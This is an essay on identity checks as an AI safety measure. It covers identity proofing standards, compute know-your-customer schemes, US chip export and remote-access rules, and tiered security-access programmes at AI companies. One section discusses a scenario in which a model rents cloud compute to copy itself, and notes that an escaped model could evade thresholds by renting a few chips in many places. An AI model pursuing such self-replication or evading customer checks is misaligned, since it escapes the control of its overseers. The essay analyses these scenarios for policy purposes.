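# The surveillance cost of identity verification as an AI safety control

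## What an identity check on AI use involves

An identity check ties an account or an action to a particular person or organisation. Banks and mobile phone companies have run such checks for years. Companies that sell access to artificial intelligence now run them too, and some researchers want governments to require them at firms that rent out compute, the computing power developers need to train and run AI models. The checks are meant to prevent serious misuse. A customer who has shown a passport may be less willing to ask a model for help with a cyberattack, and if the customer asks anyway, investigators have a name to start from. But the checks also create records that link a named person to what they asked and did. People disagree about how much protection the checks provide and how much surveillance they involve.

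Identity checks on AI use follow a pattern from finance. Banks developed know-your-customer (KYC) rules, under which they establish who a client is, assess the risk and keep records. US financial firms follow a version called the Customer Identification Program. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed applying the same duty to companies that rent out AI chips.

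### Identification, verification, authentication, authorisation

People tend to lump four operations together as "checking ID", and a bank carries out all of them. Identification is working out which one person a new customer is, which a clerk does from their name and date of birth. Verification is making sure that the customer's passport belongs to them, which the clerk does by comparing the photograph with their face. Authentication happens when the customer later types a PIN at a cash machine, which shows that the account holder, or somebody else who knows the PIN, has come back. Authorisation is deciding what the customer may do, such as withdraw 500 euros a day but not 5,000.

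*Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025), the standard of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), groups the first two as "identity proofing", which it divides into resolution (which person is this?), validation (is the evidence genuine and accurate?) and verification (does it belong to the applicant?). Companies usually call the whole procedure identity verification. An ordinary login involves none of it. OpenAI, for instance, uses an email address and password to authenticate a user (*Europe privacy policy*, 2026), which shows that the same user has returned, but not who that user is.

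The safety argument for identity checks depends on authorisation. A company that has verified a user's name still does not know what the user intends. The check prevents harm only if someone acts on the result, for example by withholding a risky capability or keeping out a user the company has already banned.

### The four points of control

Identity checks can start where developers rent compute. Few developers can afford to build their own data centres, so most rent chips from a cloud company. Egan and Heim worried that a foreign military could use the cloud to access chips that US export controls stop it from buying, and that someone could train a dangerous model without the government noticing. Cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour and can convert those hours into a total number of computing operations, so they could check only customers above a set amount. They can also cut off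 a customer at any time, whereas nobody can recall a chip after export.

Identity checks can also apply to customers of a finished model, who reach it through a chat page or an API, the interface software uses to send requests to a model on its developer's servers. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says in its help page *Identity verification on Claude* that it checks identity to prevent abuse, enforce its usage policies and meet legal obligations. Users may have to verify their identity when they try to access "certain capabilities". When Anthropic introduced the check, a spokesperson said it applied where the company saw signs of fraud or abuse, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude*. It is harder for a banned user to get another passport than to open another account with a new email address, which takes minutes.

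Operators of forums, social networks and other online services have a different problem, since AI can now imitate their human users. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, list three abuses: fake accounts that pose as people who do not exist, networks of automated accounts that return after every ban, and AI agents that misrepresent whose goals they serve. To stop these, an operator needs to know that a real person is behind an account, and perhaps that this person has only one. The operator does not need the person's name, so Adler and colleagues propose a cryptographic credential that omits it.

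The last thing a check may need to identify is the AI agent itself, a program in which a model carries out tasks on its own and may open accounts or buy services. Egan and Heim imagine a model that spreads like a computer worm and rents more compute to copy itself; a provider that accepts only legitimate legal entities as customers would block the rental. An agent has no face or passport, and Temoshok and colleagues limit their guidelines to natural persons. So in practice, checking an agent means using a label or credential to trace it to a person or organisation responsible for it.

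### A document-and-selfie check, step by step

Anthropic outsources its identity checks to Persona, which runs them for other businesses and, as Biometric Update reported, also supplies age checks for ChatGPT. The NIST guidelines are a useful benchmark for each step. US federal agencies must follow them, but private companies can choose whether to do so. The error rates that follow are the highest NIST allows for a vendor that claims to conform, not measurements of Persona's system.

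To begin an identity check, Anthropic asks for a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may ask for a live selfie taken with a phone. Someone verifying for an organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic does not accept photocopies, screenshots or mobile driving licences, although Temoshok and colleagues count mobile licences as evidence of identity. Under its *Processor Privacy Policy* (2026), the vendor, Persona, may also collect the user's IP address (the network address of the connection), device identifiers, and account details from the user's phone carrier.

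Software then checks the document for the right layout and security features and for signs of tampering, and compares the machine-readable strip with the printed text. Another vendor, Entrust, also compares the document with leaked identities and may read security chips, according to its *Identity Verification Services Product Privacy Notice*. Temoshok and colleagues let the software accept up to one in ten fraudulent documents and reject up to one in ten genuine ones. That is a loose standard for a control against serious misuse, but the vendor must also confirm the name, date of birth and other core details with a source such as a motor vehicle department. Persona draws on government registries, credit bureaus, utility companies, mobile networks and postal databases.

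For the face match, the software extracts facial geometry from the document photograph and the selfie and compares the two. Temoshok and colleagues are much stricter here, allowing the software to wrongly match two different people at most once in 10,000 comparisons and to turn away the document's rightful owner at most once in 100. No demographic group may have error rates more than 25 per cent worse than the population as a whole.

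They also permit the vendor to compare a face with everyone already on file, to catch a person enrolling twice under different names. At most one search in 1,000 may produce a false hit, and a human must review a hit before the vendor refuses anyone. The difference matters for privacy because the vendor can delete both scans after a one-to-one match, but has to keep everyone's face on file to run this wider search.

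A printed photograph held up to the camera might also match, so the vendor tests whether a live person is present. The test must let through fewer than seven in a hundred impostor attempts. In newer attacks, the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds an AI-generated video into the connection between the phone and the vendor's server. Temoshok and colleagues regard every form of remote checking as vulnerable to this in some way. They require vendors to look for virtual cameras and traces of manipulation. Where an employee watches by video, vendors must also make unpredictable requests, such as asking the applicant to move an object in front of their face. Temoshok and colleagues concede that live-person tests do not cover every case. Adler and colleagues had already urged standards bodies in 2024 to reconsider how much to trust a selfie.

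These tests catch different kinds of fraud. Someone using a stolen but genuine passport has to beat the face match and the live-person test. Someone who puts their own photograph on an invented passport passes both, and can be caught only by the document test or the check against outside records.

Next the vendor screens the applicant against lists. Temoshok and colleagues require a search of death records, which exposes some stolen and invented identities. They also recommend checking, among other things, whether the phone number has recently moved to a new device and whether earlier fraud reports mention the applicant. The other relevant lists depend on the purpose. For compute, Egan and Heim suggest the Entity List, the US government's register of organisations under export restrictions. They also propose that providers report customers who fit a high-risk profile.

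The vendor then returns a status such as "verified" or "not verified" to its client, here the AI company, along with supporting signals, and the client can usually open what the user submitted, according to Persona's *Your identity matters. So does your privacy*. For Claude, Anthropic leaves the images on Persona's systems and does not copy them, but its staff can view the records when they need to, for example to review an appeal. OpenAI lists expired or blurry documents and selfies that do not match among the common reasons for failure. Anthropic allows several attempts and then offers a help form. Temoshok and colleagues also require the vendor to send a notice to a confirmed address, so that a person whose identity someone else has used can object.

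Persona destroys face scans when the check is complete or within three years of the person's last contact with it, depending on the client's instructions, unless the law requires it to keep them. Entrust's *Identity Verification Services Facial Scan and Audio Recording Policy* sets a limit of 365 days. NIST sets no specific limit and asks only for a public default retention period and a deletion process. Deleting this data conflicts with enforcing bans, because a company that wants to recognise a banned user's passport or face a year later has to keep some trace of it, or have the vendor keep one.

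### What a provider already knows

How much privacy a user loses to an identity check depends on what the company already holds, which is a good deal. The table compares the data OpenAI collects from ordinary users under its *US privacy policy* (2026) with what a document-and-selfie check can add. The additions come from Persona's policy and from Anthropic's clause on verification data, which the trade site Biometric Update quoted in *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback*.

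| Kind of data | What the provider has without a check | What a check can add |
|---|---|---|
| Name and date of birth | Whatever the user typed | The details on a government document |
| Email and phone | Contact details for the account | A comparison with phone-carrier and other outside records |
| Network address and device | IP address, rough location, device identifiers | Much the same data, now also with the vendor |
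| Payment card | Payment details and purchase history of paying users | Little that is new |
| Prompts and files | The content itself | No new content, but a confirmed name to attach to it |
| Identity document | Normally nothing | An image of the document and its number |
| Face | Nothing, unless the user uploads a picture | A photo or video and a template of facial geometry |

What an identity check adds depends on how identifiable the user already is. If a user pays by card under her own name, her bank has already checked her passport, so an investigator with a court order could probably find her without a selfie. For her, the check mostly adds a face scan and a document image, which one more company now holds and could lose. If another user has a free account with a throwaway email address and hides his network address, the check creates a link to his legal name where there may have been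 none.

Business customers start from a different baseline. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API use for up to 30 days to monitor for abuse, but it can approve customers for arrangements that exclude their content. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* dates the clause on verification data to 8 July 2026 and limits that change to consumer accounts, since separate commercial terms govern its developer platform. Egan and Heim argue that their scheme for compute requires no sacrifice of privacy because providers already know how much each customer uses. That is true of usage figures, but not of identity checks or government reports that the provider did not already carry out.

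### Anonymity, pseudonymity and linkability

Engineers have precise terms for how the two users differ. *A terminology for talking about privacy by data minimization* (Pfitzmann and Hansen, 2010) sets out the vocabulary, and *Privacy Considerations for Internet Protocols* (Cooper, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2013) gives short definitions. A person is anonymous if an observer cannot pick them out from a set of others, called the anonymity set. A pseudonym is a name someone uses in one setting to avoid revealing the names others know them by. An account name like "user48213" can serve as one. Two items are unlinkable if an observer cannot tell, with useful confidence, whether they are related. Linkability means the observer can tell, for example, that two prompts or two accounts belong to the same person.

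All of this depends on who is observing. A forum member may be pseudonymous to readers while the company that runs the forum knows the member's legal name.

Linking a user's prompts to one another can reveal who wrote them, even without an identity document. Suppose a service has 10,000 users and an observer sees one prompt that any of them could have written. The observer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing the writer. If the observer can link that prompt to a second one that mentions a small town, perhaps 20 candidates remain, and a third about a rare illness may leave one. An account links prompts automatically because it collects everything its owner types under one pseudonym. When the owner later passes an identity check, the confirmed name attaches to the account's whole stored history, including prompts from months when the owner had no reason to expect this.

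## The case for checking who rents large amounts of computing power

A chat service stores what its users type, while a company that rents out chips often cannot see what its customers run. It does know how much computing power each one uses, because it bills them for it. Supporters of identity checks on compute therefore think a government can find out who is training the most powerful models without anybody reading a prompt. They also think so few customers rent on that scale that the government can leave almost everyone else alone.

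### Egan and Heim's scheme

Microsoft had already called for KYC in AI when Egan and Heim published a proposal in 2023 for how it might work. They started from a gap in US law. The chip export controls of October 2022 did not stop Chinese companies from renting computing power, and American cloud companies had no duty to verify who their customers were. A bill introduced in Congress in July 2023 would have banned rentals to Chinese companies. Egan and Heim opposed a ban because they thought it would make American firms lose market share and push China towards its own supply. They wanted the government to find out first who was renting what.

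Egan and Heim's check begins when a customer's total computing operations reach a threshold. The provider calculates the total by multiplying the billed chip-hours by the number of operations each chip can perform in an hour. AMD's MI325X chip, for example, can perform 1,300 trillion operations a second, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. posts official H200 and MI325X AI GPU export rules to China*. A customer who rents 1,000 of them for 30 days uses 720,000 chip-hours, or at most 3.4 × 10^24 operations, since chips rarely run at full speed. Egan and Heim suggested starting the check at the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, leading models of 2023. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, around six times what this customer used.

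One difficulty is that a customer's total use becomes known only as it accumulates. Egan and Heim answer that customers have to request enough chips to reach the threshold in advance, because chips are scarce and developers want thousands of them wired together in one place. They add that orders worth tens of millions of dollars usually go through a sales team. For customers who approach the threshold gradually, they suggest sending warnings at 50 and 80 per cent and cutting off access at 100 per cent for anyone who hasn't passed the check. They expect few borderline cases, since most customers use either far less than the threshold or far more.

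The provider then has to establish who the customer is. Egan and Heim's list includes the company's proof of incorporation, its tax number and the names of its directors, senior managers and board members. For key staff, and for anyone who controls the company or owns at least a quarter of it, the list includes full name and aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and the number of a government identity document. The provider checks these details against public registries, asks in general terms what the compute is for and who the customer might sublet it to, and keeps a record of every above-threshold customer it accepts or refuses.

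The compute provider must also report some customers to the government, most obviously organisations already under sanctions or export restrictions. Egan and Heim would also consider unclear funding and requests for much more compute than developers of leading models normally use. Such requests might reveal an unusually large project before it starts. Other suggested warning signs are network addresses in a "country of concern", board members with significant ties to one, or a manager affiliated with a research institute from one. Even under a scheme that affects very few people, a scientist could end up in a government file because of such an affiliation, without having done anything suspicious.

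The government could order a provider to pause or end a customer's access, and fine providers that ignored the rules. Egan and Heim cite banking as evidence that fines are needed. American regulators did not enforce the reporting duties in the Bank Secrecy Act between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty, but so did evasion. Customers split large cash deposits into sums below the $10,000 reporting limit, a practice called structuring, which later became a crime in itself.

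A developer could try the same with compute by dividing a training run among several accounts or cloud companies. Egan and Heim propose that providers look for one customer posing as many, and compare customer lists with competitors. For the comparison, they mention private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the names on both their lists without showing each other the rest. This protects the other customers quite well, but it works only if the companies have reliable names for customers who are still below the threshold, and the threshold was supposed to exempt those customers.

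### How much of the information is new

Egan and Heim say their scheme needs no access to a customer's code or data. Some providers have designed "confidential computing" services that make it technically impossible for the provider to see either. Egan and Heim also argue that ownership details should be easy to obtain because companies already keep them for their banks.

This argument is persuasive for a large developer. A company that spends $50 million on a training run, the estimated cost of GPT-4 cited by Egan and Heim, has lawyers, investors and a bank, and its directors' names are often public. A cloud company would now also hold copies of their home addresses and passport numbers, which usually aren't public. The directors would lose some privacy, but they have agreed to run a company, and some disclosure is normal in that role.

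The same restraint limits what the government learns. A provider that cannot look inside a job cannot easily tell whether a customer is training a new model or running an existing one, since both can take a lot of compute. Egan and Heim suggest checking how the customer asked for the chips to be connected, which tends to differ between the two uses. They concede that the scheme would miss dangerous models that need little compute, such as some specialised models relevant to biological and chemical weapons. They chose not to lower the threshold enough to catch these because providers would then collect too much information for it to be useful.

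### When the customer is an AI system

In a footnote, Egan and Heim give the example of a model that rents compute to copy itself. Such a model might get an email address and a means of payment, but under their scheme it would also need a registered company with identifiable owners. It would probably have to deceive or recruit a person, who could then refuse, make a mistake or tell someone.

This is a good argument for checking identities at cloud companies, but it fits poorly with a high threshold. Running a copy of a model takes a tiny fraction of the compute used to train it. An escaped model could rent a few dozen chips, in many places, and stay far below the amount that triggers a check. To stop it, providers would have to check small customers too. Egan and Heim focus on model development and leave running models at scale to other work, so the footnote is better read as describing an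 extra benefit than as something their threshold would deliver.

### The 2024 proposal for cloud customers

The US government's first attempt at a general duty to verify cloud customers' identities set no minimum amount of rented computing power. In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify foreign account holders, because hackers abroad were renting American servers to attack American targets. President Biden's AI order of October 2023 added a requirement to report foreigners who train large AI models. On 29 January 2024 the department published a proposed rule to carry out both orders.

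The proposal covered American companies that sell "infrastructure as a service", which means processing power, storage or networking on which customers run their own software, and it extended to foreign firms that resell it. Even free trials counted. Each provider would have had to write and operate a customer identification programme, as banks do. From a foreign customer it would collect:

- name and address
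- means and source of payment
- email address and telephone number
- the IP addresses from which the customer used the account, with times.

It would also verify the identity of the customer and any beneficial owners, and keep the records for two years after the account closed.

Providers would have sent the department a yearly certification of how their programme worked. They would also have reported any foreign customer who trained a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity. The department left the technical test for which models counted to be set later. It could also have told providers to restrict accounts from particular foreign countries or persons that it linked to malicious cyber activity.

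The comment period closed in April 2024. Some commenters argued that KYC does little to reduce cloud abuse. The department had not finalized the rule when Biden left office in January 2025. Trump then revoked the 2023 order, which had called for the AI reports, but left the 2021 order in place. The 2026 chip rules amend the export regulations, a separate body of law, and do not revive the proposal.

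### January 2026: checks as a condition of sale

The next identity-checking requirement came in a rule that loosened export controls. Until January 2026, the Commerce Department presumed it would refuse licences to export advanced AI chips to China. The *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued by the department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and weaker chips. A maker may ship to China and Macau no more than half as much of a product as it ships to customers in the United States.

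One condition is that the company receiving the chips must use "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to prevent unauthorised remote access. The exporter must describe those procedures in its application and list any remote users who are in China, Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Belarus or Venezuela, or whose ultimate parent company is based there. The American government therefore receives customer names, though from few applicants. The bureau expected about 100 more licence applications a year.

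The weakness is that a company in China carries out the check, on users who may also be in China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) says it is structurally very difficult to verify what happens to the chips there, because buyers can move them after import and shell companies can hide who benefits. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the AI policy research institute IAPS, estimates that the cap would allow about 890,000 chips and concludes that nobody can feasibly control who uses them, so some of the benefit will reach the Chinese military. Both papers criticize the sale, but they also support Egan and Heim's preference for renting, because an operator within reach of American law can shut off a tenant it has misjudged, whereas after a sale the KYC procedure depends on the buyer keeping its promise.

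Rentals remained largely outside the export rules. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the bureau concluded in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to the rules, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. Also in January 2026, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Commerce Department explicit power to control foreigners' remote use of restricted technology but would not itself specify what cloud companies must ask their customers. The large majority shows how little support the old exemption still had in the House. A House vote alone does not change the law, however, and in November the department acted by regulation.

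### The rule of 19 November 2026

The bureau's announcement of the new rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), oddly credits the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. "Super intelligence" is now the US government's official term for artificial intelligence. The rule's stated purpose is to stop companies from getting round the chip restrictions by renting computing power in third countries.

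Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know the chips will go to a data centre that gives certain companies access to a large amount of compute. The rule covers companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. If a data centre takes on such customers after the chips arrive, the owner, the operator or whoever makes the transfer needs the licence. The government decides each application on its merits, so the rule is closer to Egan and Heim's targeted control than to the ban they opposed.

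"Large" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). To find a chip's TPP, take the trillions of operations it can perform each second and multiply by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. The MI325X performs 1,300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

1,300 × 16 = 20,800 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 20,800 ≈ 576.9 chips

It takes 577 of these chips to exceed the limit. Nvidia's H200 performs about 990 trillion operations a second at the same bit length, or roughly 15,800 TPP, so about 760 of them reach the limit. Newer chips are faster, so fewer are needed to reach it.

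TPP measures capacity, as horsepower does for an engine, whereas Egan and Heim wanted to count the work done. At 40 per cent of full speed, 577 MI325X chips would need more than two years to perform the operations that went into GPT-4. The November threshold is therefore much lower for anyone renting for a few months, and a data centre can cross it on the first day. That suits a rule meant to cover running models as well as training them. Still, at an assumed price of two dollars per chip per hour, renting 577 chips costs about $830,000 a month, so hardly any private person will reach the limit by accident.

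### What operators must find out

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to perform "robust due diligence on their customers", which must cover direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in Macau or the embargoed countries. In practice, an operator has to find out where a customer has its headquarters, who its ultimate parent is, who owns or controls it through any chain of holding companies, and how much compute it and similar customers can use. Individuals matter mainly as owners under this rule, whereas the 2024 proposal started from an account holder's personal details.

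A customer's use of the chips also matters, because the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people. An operator that relies on this exemption for a Chinese retailer needs some reason to believe that the retailer is running a recommender system and not training a language model. Egan and Heim found that this is hard to establish without looking at the customer's work.

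The duty also continues after the sale. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, points out that the control applies when a data centre changes its use of the chips, even if the current holder took no part in the original export. Data centres that share work and data over a network count as one, so a company cannot stay under the limit by splitting a customer's work across linked sites. Whether a company needs a licence depends on what it knows, but "knowledge" in export law includes being aware that something is highly probable, and a company that deliberately avoids asking can still be liable.

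A case in Malaysia shows why the bureau wants more than the name on the contract. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips at a data centre in Johor on behalf of the Chinese company Alibaba. A data centre operator that asked only for its customer's name would have recorded "Speedmatrix". Ownership records might not have helped either, since one firm can act for another without belonging to it. The operator would have had to ask whom Speedmatrix was running the chips for, much as Egan and Heim suggested asking about sublets. The November rule covers indirect access, so it includes such arrangements, but enforcing it depends on somebody asking and getting an honest answer.

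Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The public can comment until 19 January. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this chip requirement as long as exporters file reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

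Egan and Heim wanted to keep compute from hostile militaries and to let the government know about risky AI development at home. American law has addressed only the first aim. Both 2026 rules depend on where users and their parent companies are based, so neither would require anyone to report it if a wholly American company rented 50,000 chips in Ohio to train a risky model.

### How many people each check would reach

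To apply a rule only to foreigners, a cloud company has to ask all its customers whether they are foreign and verify their answers. The 2024 proposal reserved its full identity check for foreign customers, but providers would have had to establish whether each account holder was American. A student in Chicago with a free trial would have had to give some evidence of who she was before the provider could exempt her from the full check.

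Supporters of a threshold have a good answer, which is to check volume before identity. The provider knows from the bill how much computing power a customer uses, even without the customer's name. Only customers who pass the limit, American or not, have to say who they are, so the student is never asked.

A computing threshold would affect far fewer people than the 2024 proposal. Egan and Heim expected theirs to cover a handful of models in 2023. Suppose that it now covers 100 customers, each with 20 directors, managers and owners whose details the provider must collect. That makes 2,000 people, nearly all of them senior figures in technology companies. The 2024 proposal would have applied to every customer of every American cloud provider, and Amazon's cloud division alone advertises millions of customers. Even if most of them had only needed to show that they were American, the proposal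 would have reached at least a thousand times as many people.

| Scheme | What triggers a check | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim, 2023 | Total operations near the level of the leading models | A small number of developers, with their directors and owners |
| Commerce Department proposal, 2024 | Opening a cloud account | Every customer, to sort American from foreign; then foreign customers in full |
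| Chip export rule, January 2026 | An application to export certain chips to China | Remote users of those chips |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | More than 12,000,000 TPP for companies based in China and similar countries | Customers of large data centres, with their parents and owners |

The November rule falls between the two, and its reach depends on whether operators count customers' use together or separately. A data centre with fewer than 577 MI325X chips in total and no linked sites cannot cross the limit, so its operator does not need to question customers under the rule. The operator of a larger one may have to. Morrison Foerster advise operators to consider separating the compute that serves Chinese-owned customers from the rest, which suggests that several small customers' combined use could reach the limit. If so, operators also have to know who owns their small customers,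 despite the threshold. Applying the limit to each customer separately would avoid this, but a company could then get around it by renting through several subsidiaries.

A narrow scheme may also widen over time. Egan and Heim wrote that the compute used for leading models was doubling every six to twelve months. At that pace, the largest training runs grow eightfold to sixty-fourfold in three years, and a threshold fixed at the level of GPT-4 covers many more developers as they scale up too. Keeping the scheme narrow would mean raising the threshold, but more efficient training is a reason to lower it, since a model as dangerous as today's would take less compute to train. Egan and Heim therefore wanted regular reviews, and allowed that the threshold might rise if society became better at handling the risks.

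They also suggested combining their scheme with Trump's 2021 order, which already provided for checks on cloud accounts of every size. The combined scheme would apply light checks "across the board" and thorough ones to the largest users. That would help against split accounts and against a model renting a few chips for itself, but it would also mean checking the student in Chicago. The privacy argument for checking compute is strong only for the largest users, where the provider can use its bills to decide whom to ask for identification.

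## The case for checking who uses the most capable models

A company that runs a model receives every request its customers type, while one that rents out chips sees little more than billing information. In principle, the company running the model could look for misuse in the requests without checking who its customers are. OpenAI and Anthropic do screen requests, using automated filters called classifiers, but both have concluded that for some kinds of work they also need to know who is asking.

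### The same request from a defender and an attacker

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code". A programmer might type this to fix the flaws, and someone who has stolen the code might type it to break in. Refusing the request leaves the flaws in the programmer's software, but answering it also helps the thief.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows why reading the request more closely may not settle the matter:

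odds of an attacker after reading = odds before reading × (chance that an attacker would write this ÷ chance that a defender would write this)

When the two chances are equal, the fraction is 1 and the company learns nothing. It can still change the first term by finding out about the customer. A passport alone changes it little, since attackers have passports too, although some may not want to show them. Evidence of the customer's work changes it more, and the passport ties that evidence to the applicant. The company can then loosen its filters for a group in which attackers are rare and keep them tight for everyone else. If it had one setting for all users, any loosening would help attackers as well as legitimate users.

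OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) showed how responses differ across three levels of access. The first request asked for an exploit, code that takes advantage of a flaw, for a published vulnerability in React, a common toolkit for building websites. For an ordinary user, either GPT-5.5 refused and offered safer help, such as a scanner that finds affected versions, or a filter blocked the request. For a vetted user, the same model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on. The second request was to run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5 refused even for the vetted user, and only GPT-5.5-Cyber, which fewer customers can use, built the attack.

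The second request did not show who owned the website, so at the top level, protecting a stranger's site depends on OpenAI choosing its customers well and noticing when one misbehaves.

How widely this argument applies depends on how many requests are ambiguous. A request to steal somebody's password is unambiguous, and companies train their models to refuse it from anyone. Filters are also getting better at distinguishing between tasks. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, anyone can now use that model to find vulnerabilities, but its safeguards still stop it from developing exploits. Anthropic therefore no longer needs an identity check for the request that OpenAI used as its example in February. The new security filters should also interrupt users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, about 60 per cent less often per session than the old ones.

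Better filters could reduce the number of people who need checking, but each new model brings abilities that its developer may not want to give to everyone. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes "a major challenge" in building safeguards that are both strong and precise enough for security work. Through Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, the company gave selected organisations its strongest model while it worked on those safeguards.

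A second argument is that defenders who get a powerful model first can repair their software before attackers have anything as good. Flynn (2026), in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, which announced Google's programme, calls this period a "vital adaptation window". A company that relies on this argument needs to show only that the people it lets in will use the time well, not that the people it leaves out are dangerous. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, also treats customer checks as a temporary measure while society adapts, after which companies could release the capability more widely. On either version, a company that still checks customers for the same capability years later needs a new justification.

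### OpenAI's verification of developers

OpenAI was already checking developers before it offered trusted access for security work. In April 2025 it introduced verification for organisations that use its API, IT Brew reported in *OpenAI’s API verification for orgs a ‘first step,’ say analysts*. An organisation could get access to more advanced models and features if someone submitted a government ID from a supported country. Each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. OpenAI said that a small minority of developers deliberately broke its usage policies, but did not tell IT Brew which threats had prompted the change. Bloomberg had reported in January that Microsoft's researchers saw people they believed were linked to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, extracting a large amount of data through OpenAI's API.

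OpenAI's current rules, set out in *API Organization Verification*, are broader. OpenAI may ask for business verification, identity verification or both before a customer can use certain products, features, models or programmes. A business gives its legal name, address and contact details. OpenAI may also ask for a tax or registration number, official documents, and proof that the applicant can act for the business. It may check all this against public records. The identity check, like Anthropic's, uses an identity document and sometimes a selfie.

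A person can now verify only one account or organisation, and OpenAI may block the access of anyone who tries to verify several. This makes a ban harder to escape than it was under the 90-day rule. Anyone who fails the check keeps the access they already had, but OpenAI does not explain individual decisions.

### From Trusted Access to Daybreak

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026, together with the model GPT-5.3-Codex. Individuals went through an automated identity check, companies could request access for a whole team, and a few organisations received more permissive models by invitation. In return, filters interrupted their security work less often.

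On 14 April OpenAI said it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It added levels for people willing to prove that they worked in cyber defence. People at the highest level could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, which can examine a finished program for flaws without its source code. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) also argued for identity checks on grounds of fairness. The company said it did not want to decide arbitrarily who gets to defend themselves, so it preferred "clear, objective criteria", such as strong know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which it could automate over time. A small firm or a lone researcher would then have the same chance of access as a famous company with contacts at OpenAI.

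The higher access levels mostly give users a model that refuses fewer requests. OpenAI said in May that it did not intend GPT-5.5-Cyber to be much more capable than GPT-5.5 and had trained it mainly to refuse less. A vetted user's login is therefore worth stealing, because it gives the thief looser filters without any check. Avivah Litan, an analyst at Gartner, warned IT Brew in 2025 that criminals would simply hijack verified users' credentials.

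OpenAI responded with stricter login rules. From 1 June, it required individuals with access to its most permissive models to turn on extra account protection. It then announced that all individual members would need a passkey stored on a physical device from 1 September, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. A passkey is a secret number that the device uses to compute a new signature at each login. The website checks the signature but never receives the secret, so a fake login page cannot steal it. OpenAI does not accept passkeys saved on a phone or in a password manager, and the physical key must send proof of which certified model it is. Existing members have until 1 October, according to the company's help page. Anyone who turns off the protection can lose access and has to verify their identity again.

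This stops most password theft, but not an attacker who has taken over a computer where the user is already logged in. A technical error in OpenAI's verification process also led it to remove access from some individual accounts. OpenAI apologised and asked the users to apply again.

The programme is now part of Daybreak, a set of security products that OpenAI launched in May. On 10 August, OpenAI added two levels, Blue for defensive work and Red for authorised attacks on a customer's own systems, and said it would do more to keep unauthorised users out, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026). The table shows what each level unlocks, according to OpenAI's current help page.

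| | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Not needed | Adults, organisations and governments | Organisations only |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, the newest general models | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| Specialised security models | No access | No access | GPT-5.6 Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber needs a further approval |

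An independent researcher can therefore submit a passport and a selfie, register a hardware key and pay for a plan, and still get the same refusals from the newest models as someone who did none of this. OpenAI says it is working to extend Blue to Astra, one of the stronger models, but for now the levels fit poorly with the promise in April to treat defenders "large and small" alike. The criteria have also become less objective, because OpenAI now considers factors such as an applicant's ability to "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which no identity document can show.

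### Anthropic's tiers for security work

Anthropic runs its general identity check separately from its vetting of security professionals. Requesting certain capabilities can trigger the general check, but so can what Anthropic calls "routine platform integrity checks", so a user who has asked for nothing unusual may also be asked to verify their identity.

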